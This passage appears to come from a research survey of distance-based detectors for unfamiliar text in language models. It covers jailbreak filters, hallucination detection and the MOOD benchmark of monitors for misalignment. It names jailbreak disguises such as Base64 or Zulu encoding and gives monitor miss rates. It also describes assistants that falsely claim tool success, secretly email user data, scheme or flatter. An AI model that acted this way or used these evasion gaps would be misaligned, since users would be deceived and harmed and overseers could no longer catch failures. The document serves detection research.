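*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used distance for a task closer to safety. Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. Users can try to get past it with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that disguises a harmful request as, for example, computer code or a role-playing game. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, blocked 72% of harmful prompts written in plain English but only 12% of those encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits.

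AdaptiveGuard tries to notice disguises that it hasn't met before. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. For each new prompt, it does the following:

1. Average the token vectors from the second-to-last layer.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distances to the centre of the safe prompts and the centre of the unsafe ones.
3. Flag the prompt as a new kind if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, which in the best version was higher than 99% of the training distances.

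A flagged prompt then becomes training material for the filter. The second centre matters because the filter can already label ordinary unsafe prompts, so it needs updating only for prompts far from both centres.

The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, which implies about 33 false alarms. Using energy scores led to either more misses or more false alarms. When the filter was given flagged examples of a new attack one at a time, it typically reached its best performance on that attack after two updates.

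Two features of the experiment probably made the detection easier. Training used 17,176 other jailbreaks to push the energies of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks apart, so the model already had some experience with disguised requests. The ordinary training prompts were also all shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks wrap a request in long instructions. The test did not compare prompts of similar length, so part of the score may come from length.

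All the unfamiliar prompts in the test were also harmful. One of the ten disguises was translation into Zulu, and a harmless question in Zulu would presumably also lie far from both centres. The results support using distance to find new kinds of prompt, but someone still has to judge whether a flagged prompt is dangerous.

### Matching texts for length

Saghir (2026) tested directly how much length matters in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. The study covers four tasks, each with a normal class as the reference and another class as the unfamiliar one:

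- ToxicChat has non-toxic and toxic conversations with chatbots.
- Jailbreak has ordinary prompts and jailbreaks.
- HateSpeech has ordinary and hateful tweets.
- Spam has ordinary and spam text messages.

The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 600 million parameters.

Saghir matched the texts for length by sorting them by token count into up to ten bins and drawing equal numbers of normal and unfamiliar texts from each bin that contained both. One detector was adapted from D²HScore, a method for spotting hallucinated answers. After matching, its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on Spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on Jailbreak.

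The spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the ordinary ones, so a program that only counted tokens could have done well before the texts were matched by length. A real filter might reasonably use length, but spammers can get around that by writing shorter messages. Only 30% of the Spam texts remained after matching, and the matched result applies only to lengths that both classes share.

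Not every detector depended on length. Matching texts by length changed the study's main distance score little on Spam, from 0.828 to 0.848, and did not fix that score's problem on the other tasks.

### Hateful tweets closer than ordinary ones

Saghir's main score describes each text with nine numbers instead of one pooled vector. These numbers summarise how the text's representation changes through the model, for example how much its direction shifts between neighbouring layers. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the text's nine numbers to their average over 200 to 250 normal texts.

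On length-matched tweets that were not used to develop the score, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444. In pairs of one hateful and one ordinary tweet, the ordinary tweet was more often the one farther from the reference, so a reviewer who started with the largest distances would find hateful tweets more slowly than by picking at random. A simple linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine numbers reached 0.644, so the numbers did contain useful information about hate speech.

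The pattern was the same on ToxicChat, where the classifier scored 0.656 and the distance scored 0.457, although the distance's score is uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing. On the other two tasks, the distance ranked texts in the right direction, scoring 0.742 on Spam and 0.657 on Jailbreak.

Saghir chose the nine numbers from 21 candidates using labels from the four tasks, which could have produced a reversal by accident. But when Saghir chose them again without labels from the task being tested, HateSpeech and ToxicChat still scored about 0.43. Four other models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern on all the tasks, except that one scored exactly 0.5 on ToxicChat.

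A stronger check used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. After an inconclusive first test, Saghir fixed the procedure before extracting anything from the official test set. The distance then scored 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. It ranked the text slightly backwards, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. In another test planned in advance, ironic tweets counted as unfamiliar and ordinary tweets as familiar. The distance scored 0.435, and a classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.614.

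The distance was clearly better than guessing in five of the ten further evaluations that Saghir had data for, and the results were inconclusive in the other five, so the reversal is not universal. The clear successes included telling news topics apart and detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model.

It also doesn't come only from the unusual nine-number description. Saghir also tried averaging the final-layer tokens and measuring the distance to the ten nearest reference texts. The table compares both distances with an energy score averaged over all positions in the text. The AUROCs are for length-matched texts from the data used to develop the method, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

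| Unfamiliar class | Energy | Distance to neighbours, averaged tokens | Distance, nine numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.607 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.775 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Spam | 0.338 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| Sports news (reference: world news) | 0.658 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Every score ranks at least one class backwards. The energy score does best on toxic conversations, where both distances fail, but it fails on spam, where both distances do well.

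Distances seem to work better for a new subject than for a new tone or opinion. When Xiao and Fan treated positive IMDB film reviews as familiar and negative ones as unfamiliar, average AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 across all 33 ways of representing the texts, where 0.5 is chance level. The rule is only rough, since some of their representations reached about 0.7 on shorter film reviews. Saghir's neighbour distance also reached only 0.573 when the familiar and unfamiliar texts were different types of banking request.

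### Centre and spread

The centre of the hateful tweets is farther from the reference than that of ordinary tweets, the reverse of what one might guess. This happens because the hateful tweets are packed more tightly around their centre.

Suppose each text is a single number $z$, the reference centre is $\mu$, and a group of texts has its own centre $\nu$. The distance of a text from the reference splits into two parts:

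$$z-\mu=(z-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$$

Squaring this gives $(z-\nu)^2$, $(\nu-\mu)^2$ and a cross term, $2(z-\nu)(\nu-\mu)$. The deviations $z-\nu$ average to zero within the group, so the cross term disappears on average and leaves

$$\operatorname{mean}\,(z-\mu)^2=(\nu-\mu)^2+\operatorname{mean}\,(z-\nu)^2$$

The first term is how far the group's centre has moved, and the second is the group's variance. The same holds for the Mahalanobis distance in many dimensions. If $P$ is the inverse covariance matrix of the reference texts and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the group, the mean squared distance is

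$$(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(PC)$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries and so gives the group's total spread.

Suppose a familiar group has centre 0 and variance 4, and an unfamiliar group has centre 1 and variance 1. The mean squared distance from 0 is 0 + 4 = 4 for the familiar group and 1 + 1 = 2 for the unfamiliar group, so the unfamiliar texts are closer on average even though their centre is farther away.

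If both groups are Gaussian, ranking by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking by $z$ itself gives about 0.67, because unfamiliar texts tend to have higher values. A classifier can learn this pattern from labelled examples, but the distance is the same for +1 and −1. This small example produces nearly the same contrast as the hateful tweets.

The table shows the two parts in Saghir's length-matched tests. Each figure is the unfamiliar group's value minus the normal group's.

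| Unfamiliar class | AUROC | Centre | Spread | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.742 | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.657 | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 |
| Toxic conversations | 0.457 | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.467 | +0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | +0.27 | −1.75 | −1.48 |

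Jailbreaks were also more tightly packed than ordinary prompts, but their centre had moved far enough to offset the tighter packing, which was not the case in the bottom four rows.

Saghir doesn't establish why these groups are so compact. Hateful tweets may resemble one another, while ordinary tweets cover everything else people write about. Differences in how the datasets were assembled could also explain this. Whatever the cause, a detector that flags only large distances will miss a compact group near the middle of a varied reference set, much as the Mahalanobis detector for images accepted plain black pictures.

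### Why equalising the spread is not a repair

If the difference in spread causes the reversal, removing it should improve the ranking. Saghir tested this by scaling the unfamiliar points' distances from their group's centre until both groups had the same total spread. In the example with variances 4 and 1, this doubles each unfamiliar text's distance from its group's centre at 1. The mean squared distance is then 4 for familiar text and 5 for unfamiliar text, and the AUROC rises from about 0.41 to 0.54.

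On the real data, equalising the spread raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545 and for toxic conversations from 0.457 to 0.572. It lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam's wider spread had been helping the detector. For Civil Comments, the unfamiliar group's mean squared distance became larger than the familiar group's, but the AUROC reached only 0.488. This can happen because AUROC depends on how individual texts rank, which a group's average distance doesn't determine.

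The experiment supports the explanation, but an overseer couldn't fix the detector this way. Choosing which points to move requires knowing which texts are hateful, and an overseer who knew that wouldn't need the detector. The moved points also may not correspond to any text that someone could write.

Flagging small distances instead of large ones would improve the detection of hateful tweets but ruin the detection of spam. Using a few labelled examples to choose the direction for each task raised the average AUROC over the four main tasks from 0.575 to 0.625. But the same examples can be used to train a classifier, which did better on hateful tweets and toxic conversations.

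Saghir also tried two changes that need only normal texts. Flagging unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.468 to 0.502 but lowered it on Spam from 0.831 to 0.691. Scaling the descriptions to unit length, which had helped most image networks, brought Civil Comments to 0.521, still statistically compatible with guessing.

These experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models may arrange texts differently. Anyone relying on distances in a larger model should first check the ranking on labelled, length-matched examples of the texts they most want to catch.

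## Can distance show that a generated answer is wrong?

Saghir's detectors scored texts that people had written. An overseer also needs to know whether the text a model writes is correct. Language models whose output layers already compute distances seem worth examining for this purpose. Several exist, though their developers built them mainly to make predictions easier to interpret.

### Language models with prototypes

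Baek and colleagues' harmonic GPT-2 model, which has 128 million parameters, reached a validation perplexity of 23.2, compared with 23.5 for the ordinary version. A perplexity of 23 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 23 equally likely tokens. The distance-based layer therefore did not make the model less accurate at this size. The small gain may not come from the layer, because the harmonic model was also trained with a learning rate ten times as high.

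They also checked how regularly each model arranged related words, for example whether the step from "jump" to "jumped" matched the step from "fasten" to "fastened". The harmonic model was more regular on all twelve relations, but this doesn't show whether its distances grow on strange text.

Miller-Golub and colleagues tested their distance-based output layers on GPT, BERT and Qwen-style models. Their main charts scale every result relative to the Euclidean version, so they show which layer did better but not how much the layers raised perplexity. Cosine did well on GPT and BERT, but no layer was satisfactory on the Qwen-style model. The team also recommends Minkowski distance with an exponent of 2 over Euclidean distance. The two are mathematically identical, so any difference in their results must come from the implementation, the settings or chance. Small differences between the other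 layers could have the same causes.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduced PRISM, a family of models with about 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. A PRISM prototype stands for a cluster of similar contexts rather than for a token. The model computes the cosine similarity between the representation $h$ and every prototype $p_i$, replaces negative values with zero, and keeps only the largest few as activations $a_i$. This splits the representation into two parts:

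$$h=\sum_i a_i p_i+r$$

The residual $r$ is the part of $h$ that the active prototypes don't explain. The output layer multiplies the prototype part and the residual by its weights, so a developer can see how much each prototype adds to each token's logit. The resulting logits are the same as an ordinary layer would compute from the same $h$. The method differs from an ordinary layer in its training, which pulls prototypes and representations together and penalises long residuals.

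The table compares PRISM with ordinary models that trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model and training text | Perplexity, ordinary / PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary / PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 / 23.56 | 44.23% / 42.91% |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 / 20.22 | 46.20% / 44.88% |
| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 / 18.38 | 47.35% / 45.22% |
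| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 / 15.96 | 48.89% / 48.95% |
| 1.6B, Nemotron | 15.50 / 17.90 | 49.67% / 47.32% |

The largest FineWeb-Edu model closed the accuracy gap, but size may not be the reason, because it also had twice as many prototypes as the smaller models and far fewer active at a time. On Nemotron, PRISM caught up only after training on five times as many tokens. Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well than training the two together. In a small model trained on children's stories, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest training context was 0.99 with joint training, but at most 0.47 when the prototypes were added later. An overseer therefore can't expect to add good prototypes to an existing language model easily.

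PRISM's main experiments trace predictions back to training text and steer the model by strengthening or weakening prototypes, but they don't test whether the model can detect unfamiliar text. Ley and colleagues point out that when the residual dominates, the model is relying on information the prototypes don't capture. A long residual could therefore serve as a warning, much as it does in ViM, but someone would first have to check that ordinary text rarely produces one.

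### When several words fit

These distances are hard to read as warnings for two reasons. Both follow from the geometry, though the papers on these models don't discuss them.

One is that language often leaves the next word open. After "The capital of France is", a model can place its representation right on the prototype for "Paris". After "My favourite colour is", it should give similar probabilities to "blue", "green" and "red". In a harmonic layer, two tokens $a$ and $b$ are equally likely only if the representation is at the same distance $d$ from both prototypes. The triangle inequality then gives

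$$\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert\le \lVert h-w_a\rVert+\lVert h-w_b\rVert=2d$$

so $d$ is at least half the gap between the prototypes. The minimum rises when more words fit. If ten prototypes all lie a distance $s$ apart, a representation equally far from all ten must be at least $0.67s$ away from each, and for very many prototypes the limit approaches $0.71s$. A large distance to the nearest prototype may therefore mean only that the sentence could continue in several ways.

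A prediction can also be confident without a small distance. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the exponent is 28, and all the wrong prototypes are equally far from the representation. The right token gets a probability of 99% once its prototype is 42% closer than the others. After that, training keeps pulling the representation closer to the right prototype, but only weakly.

PRISM partly avoids this problem because its prototypes represent contexts. One prototype responds to phrases such as "The Riverwalk in San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio" and "Jose". A representation can lie close to that prototype even when several names fit. Context prototypes therefore seem better suited to measuring familiarity than token prototypes.

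### How far a representation can travel

The other obstacle is normalisation. GPT-style models rescale each representation just before the output layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of its $D$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every representation a length of $\sqrt D$, or about 27.7 when $D$ is 768. The squared distance to a prototype then becomes

$$\lVert h-w_k\rVert^2=D+\lVert w_k\rVert^2-2\,w_k\cdot h$$

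Normalisation fixes the term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ at the constant $D$, so it can no longer grow when a representation moves away from all the prototypes at once. If a prototype has length 5, its distance from any text lies between 22.7 and 32.7. Real models also stretch and shift the normalised representation by learned amounts, which changes these limits but doesn't remove them. The harmonic layer's probabilities can become uniform far from the prototypes, but a normalised representation can't get far away, so unfamiliar text can stand out only by its direction.

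This probably affects both harmonic projects. Baek and colleagues built on NanoGPT, whose standard code normalises the representation before the output layer, and they don't mention changing it. Miller-Golub and colleagues replaced only each model's output layer. The question matters less for PRISM's prototype scores because cosine similarity ignores length.

### Withholding doubtful summaries

Researchers tried distances on generated text before building them into language models' output layers. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied summarisation and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs may harm a text-generating model even more than a classifier, because the model predicts each token from earlier ones. They used a detector for *selective generation*, in which the system withholds outputs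 that are likely to be poor.

The distance score is a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to broad background text, such as a large collection of web pages.

Detectors have since become good at identifying unfamiliar documents in summarisation. A detector by Hofmann and colleagues that learns how to weight tokens missed an average of 4.0% of unfamiliar articles across four datasets when it used the model's representations of the input, and 16.6% when it used those of the generated summary. When the researchers weighted tokens by Euclidean distance instead of dot product, the miss rate on inputs rose to 46.7%.

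Detecting an unfamiliar article is still different from detecting a bad summary. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that distance-based scores did substantially worse than trivial baselines at selective generation in a later benchmark. A likely reason is the mix of inputs. Ren and colleagues applied selective generation where the inputs had shifted away from the training data, so a detector could improve results just by withholding outputs for unfamiliar documents. If all the inputs come from one source, distance gives much less information about which outputs to withhold.

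### Familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths

It is reasonable to expect a model to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) divides uncertainty into a part that comes from the data, such as a question with several good answers, and a part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A model that has to answer where it lacks knowledge is more likely to produce a *hallucination*, a claim that is false or lacks support in the material the model should rely on. If distance measured missing knowledge, it would help to find hallucinations.

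Familiarity and truth come apart easily, though, as four invented outputs show.

| Output | Familiar from training text? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Water freezes at 0 °C at sea level. | yes | yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains. | yes | no |
| 7,391 × 4,826 = 35,668,966 | probably not | yes |
| 7,391 × 4,826 = 35,668,956 | probably not | no |

A detector that measured familiarity perfectly would flag both products and accept both sentences. It would catch one of the two falsehoods and wrongly flag one of the two truths, which is no better than guessing. Collecting more web text would not help it catch the false claim about brains, because people repeat that claim so often. The right and wrong products differ by a single digit and have the same subject and style.

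Kang and colleagues distinguish statements that contradict known facts from fabrications about things that don't exist. Distance seems more promising for fabrications, because a question about an invented person may at least contain an unfamiliar name. But the answer can still look ordinary, since a made-up biography of a chemist uses the same phrases as real ones.

### A test of 46 scores

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested this directly. They compared 46 uncertainty scores on three open models, Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using four tasks:

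- RAGTruth checks whether an answer stays within the documents supplied with the question. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia.
- LongWiki asks for long answers and checks their individual claims.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, and the right response is to say so.

Across the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each ranked among the worst five scores in ten. A third version, which reduces the number of dimensions and estimates the covariance matrix more robustly, did so in seven. If the rankings were random, a score would land in the bottom five about 1.3 times out of twelve on average.

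Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers needn't be unusual in representation space, because the model produces them in the same way as its other answers. The reference data may also help explain the result. The study fitted the distances for each task on 1,000 training examples from that task, so it apparently compared questions about nonexistent things with other questions about nonexistent things. An invented name then wouldn't stand out from the reference data. The study is therefore strong evidence against using distance to sort answers to similar questions, but weaker evidence on whether distance can flag a question from an entirely new source.

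Scores based on the probability of the answer did better overall. The simplest is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence of tokens it wrote. A hybrid score, CocoaMSP, combines this probability with how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. It was among the best at achieving both good average results and a stable rank. But no score was reliable everywhere. On RAGTruth with the larger Llama model, counting the tokens in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 scores, because longer answers gave the model more chances to hallucinate.

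The order of the scores also changed from task to task. With the model fixed, Agnimo and colleagues found that average agreement between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. These are small models from 2023, and larger ones may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to validate any score on the task where people will use it.

### Learning what a distance means

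A distance can be useless alone but still contain information that a trained predictor can use. Vazhentsev and colleagues measure distances for individual tokens and learn from labelled answers how to interpret them:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and grade the answers.
2. Collect the token representations from the good answers at every layer, and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
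3. For each new answer, compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at every layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers to ten, and train a linear regression on a separate part of the graded answers to predict quality from them. One version also uses the probability of the whole answer.

The reference set contains good answers rather than everything the model has read, so a large distance means that an answer is unlike this model's good answers. Measuring each token's distance and then averaging also prevents unusual tokens from cancelling one another out, as they can when the tokens are averaged before a single distance is measured.

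They evaluated how well the method chooses which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and the system withholds 20. Withholding at random leaves accuracy at 70% on average, while withholding only wrong answers raises it to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. If the system withholds 12 wrong and 8 right answers, accuracy rises to 62 out of 80, or 77.5%. That is a gain of 7.5 percentage points out of a possible 17.5, or 43%. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, combines this comparison across all rejection rates.

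Vazhentsev and colleagues report substantial improvements over existing methods on eleven datasets, mostly with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. This is compatible with the poor results for plain distances, because a regression can treat a small distance as a bad sign at one layer and a good sign at another. Saghir's classifier similarly worked better than the distance on the same nine numbers. The regression also needs graded answers, which an overseer may not have for a new task.

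*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) builds a similar idea into the output of a classifier on top of a language model. The output combines the input's distance to the training set, its distance to the decision boundary, and whether the model correctly predicted the closest training examples. The paper reports more dependable selective classification on shifted inputs than with existing calibration methods. Using all three makes sense because an input can be close to the training data and far from a boundary, but in a region where the model is usually wrong.

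### Distances to other things

Some distances that work better on generated answers don't involve training data. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapted two image detectors that use only the output layer's weights.

The score called NCI measures how closely the representation points towards the weight vector of the most likely token. In the Llama model they tested, the output layer has no biases, and the score becomes the largest logit divided by the length of the representation, which is the same as PostMax. The other score, fDBD, estimates how far the representation would have to move before a different token became the most likely. For the top token $a$ and an alternative $b$, that distance is

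$$\frac{|(w_a-w_b)\cdot h+(b_a-b_b)|}{\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert}$$

where the $w$ are the tokens' weight vectors and $b_a$ and $b_b$ are their biases. The score divides this by the length of the representation, measured from an estimated centre, and averages over many alternatives. Both methods then average over all the tokens in the answer. The table shows their AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to commonsense questions (CSQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

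| Score | Llama 3B, CSQA | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, CSQA | Qwen 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.668 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.772 |

Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Liu and colleagues argue that it suits reasoning tasks poorly because valid chains of reasoning vary widely. But another method that compares samples reached 0.762 on GSM8K with Qwen, so the new scores' lead can be small. The new scores also did better than perplexity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with AUROCs of about 0.68 compared with 0.64. Their advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer is a few tokens long.

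These scores come from research on unfamiliar inputs, but fDBD mainly measures the model's uncertainty about which token to write. With prototypes at −1 and +1, the boundary is at 0. An input at 100 is far from both prototypes, but it is also far from the boundary, so it looks safe before the score adjusts for length. One result suggests that reference data can hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues centred NCI on the average representation of the CSQA training questions, its AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628.

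Distance can also be measured from the text the model should rely on. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the representations of the prompt's tokens with those of the answer's tokens, and treats a large distance as a sign of hallucination. This suits a system that answers from supplied documents, because an invented detail may have no counterpart in the prompt. The method uses validation data to select the most useful parts of the network. It could still miss the error in an answer that copies a sentence from the document but drops the word "not".

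Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, measure distances among the model's own answers. They sample several answers to the same question, turn each into a vector of length 1, and add up the distances from the average vector to get a score. They report state-of-the-art hallucination detection on four question-answering datasets. The score is high when answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model repeats the same misconception in the same words ten times, all ten vectors are identical and the score is zero.

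### Energy scores for generated text

Sampling methods fail when the model is consistently wrong, and energy scores might help in those cases. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but computes energies from the logits instead of using softmax probabilities. If five sampled answers all wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, semantic entropy is zero, but the logits may still be lower than they usually are for a correct answer. Ma and colleagues report significant improvements over semantic entropy, including in cases where it fails.

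As with image classifiers, though, ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so low logits needn't mean missing knowledge.

A large vocabulary adds another difficulty, because the gap between energy and minus the largest logit can reach 10.8 for 50,000 tokens, compared with 6.9 for a thousand classes. If all 50,000 tokens have a logit of 0, the energy is −10.8. The energy is also −10.8 if one token has a logit of 10.8 and the rest are low enough to be negligible. The same energy can therefore come from a model that gives every token equal probability or from one that is almost certain of the next token.

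Where the score is computed also matters. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) includes energy as a baseline for hallucination detection and defines it from the logits that follow the input, so every answer to the same prompt gets the same energy. The score could flag a difficult question, but it can't distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one.

### Why not use likelihood?

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it seems to supply the factor $p(x)$ that an ordinary classifier lacks. An overseer could flag every prompt to which the model assigns a low probability, without using prototypes or a covariance matrix.

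Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. Generative models learn a probability density over whole pictures, and the ones they trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test pictures. Part of their explanation is that the house numbers vary less, so they fall inside the region that the CIFAR-10 pictures cover. Hateful tweets were closer than ordinary ones for much the same reason.

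A biased coin shows that the problem doesn't depend on a badly trained model. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But so many sequences have roughly 70 heads that almost every real result is one of them, and anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Similarly, a page that repeats one word may be very predictable, and so get a high likelihood, although hardly anyone writes such pages.

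Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones would catch the repeated word, but not unfamiliar text with an ordinary likelihood. Li and colleagues also considered density and diffusion models as alternatives to classifier-based detectors, and concluded that these alternatives have fundamental limitations of their own.

The probability of an answer given its question is a different quantity, and it was the strong baseline in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues. It measures the model's uncertainty about what to write. But it also falls when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, because the probability is split among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". And a model trained on thousands of repetitions of the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains may give that claim a high probability.

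## Can distance detectors catch misaligned behaviour that nobody foresaw?

Guard models such as Llama Guard are filters trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so they may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include. A distance detector needs only examples of good behaviour, so in principle it could flag a new kind of failure just because the conversation is unlike those examples.

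When distance detectors are used to look for misaligned behaviour rather than new classes, a flag means that a conversation, or the computation behind an answer, differs from a trusted set. The cause may be misbehaviour or just an unusual user.

### Seven failures left out of training

Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* avoids this problem by training its own guard models on a narrow dataset. Its benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

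The training set has about 85,000 conversations. The researchers took prompts from a public collection of chats, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to score the harm in each result. They left out seven kinds of failure, which they used only for testing:

- Jailbreaks, such as harmful requests written in code.
- False claims about tools. In one example, the assistant tries to create a playlist, gets an error, and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
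- Hidden tool use. In one example, the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime.
- Insecure code, which does what the user asked but leaves a security hole.
- Scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful plan and how to hide it.
- Extreme sycophancy, where flattery takes priority over the truth.
- Controlling advice, which subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices.

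The monitor adds an unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score:

$$S=S_{\text{guard}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

One unfamiliarity score is the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, measured in the guard model's representations. Another is the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on those safe conversations. The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven unseen failures did not influence the choice. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

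The table shows the share of each type of failure that the monitors caught when built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
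| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, so it overstates how well all three monitors catch unforeseen failures. Adding distance does improve detection, and the improvement is slightly larger when the familiar set is excluded. Even the best monitor missed about three in five of the unseen failures.

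The guard model's training set may have contained some controlling advice. The researchers had a language model check the set, and it matched 7.8% of the conversations to their description of controlling advice, a higher share than for any other failure. They attribute most such matches to mistakes by the checking model.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. In a separate set of figures, which differ slightly from the table, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the guard model's published average from 33.7% to 34.9% with 0.5% false alarms, from 38.8% to 43.1% with 1%, and from 44.1% to 56.3% with 2%. Distance added hardly anything at the strictest setting. At 1%, it helped about as much as letting the guard model alone raise twice as many false alarms.

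The MOOD researchers also compared distance with using a larger model. A monitor built on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using both unfamiliarity scores, averaged 36.7%. A guard model with 32 billion parameters and no unfamiliarity score averaged 36.0%. Much of the small monitor's advantage came from scheming, where it caught 43.3% and the large guard model caught 24.8%. The small guard model had already caught 35.8% of scheming without the unfamiliarity scores, so the similar averages are not clear evidence that distance can substitute for size. The large model did better on controlling advice, catching 86.3% compared with 74.2%.

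The gain was also much smaller for the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters. Adding both scores raised its average from 40.4% to only 40.8%, although Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. The researchers suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

### Why insecure code and tool deception get through

The distance detector let nearly all the insecure code through, which is surprising because, to a person, a conversation full of code looks very different from ordinary chat. To find out why, the researchers plotted the 32-billion-parameter guard model's representations in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other.

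Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, and adding distance improved their detection only modestly. Insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay farther from it and had the largest relative improvements, but their detection rates started near zero. For this model, adding distance raised the share of insecure code caught from 0% to only 3.2%. The share of jailbreaks caught rose much more in percentage points, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

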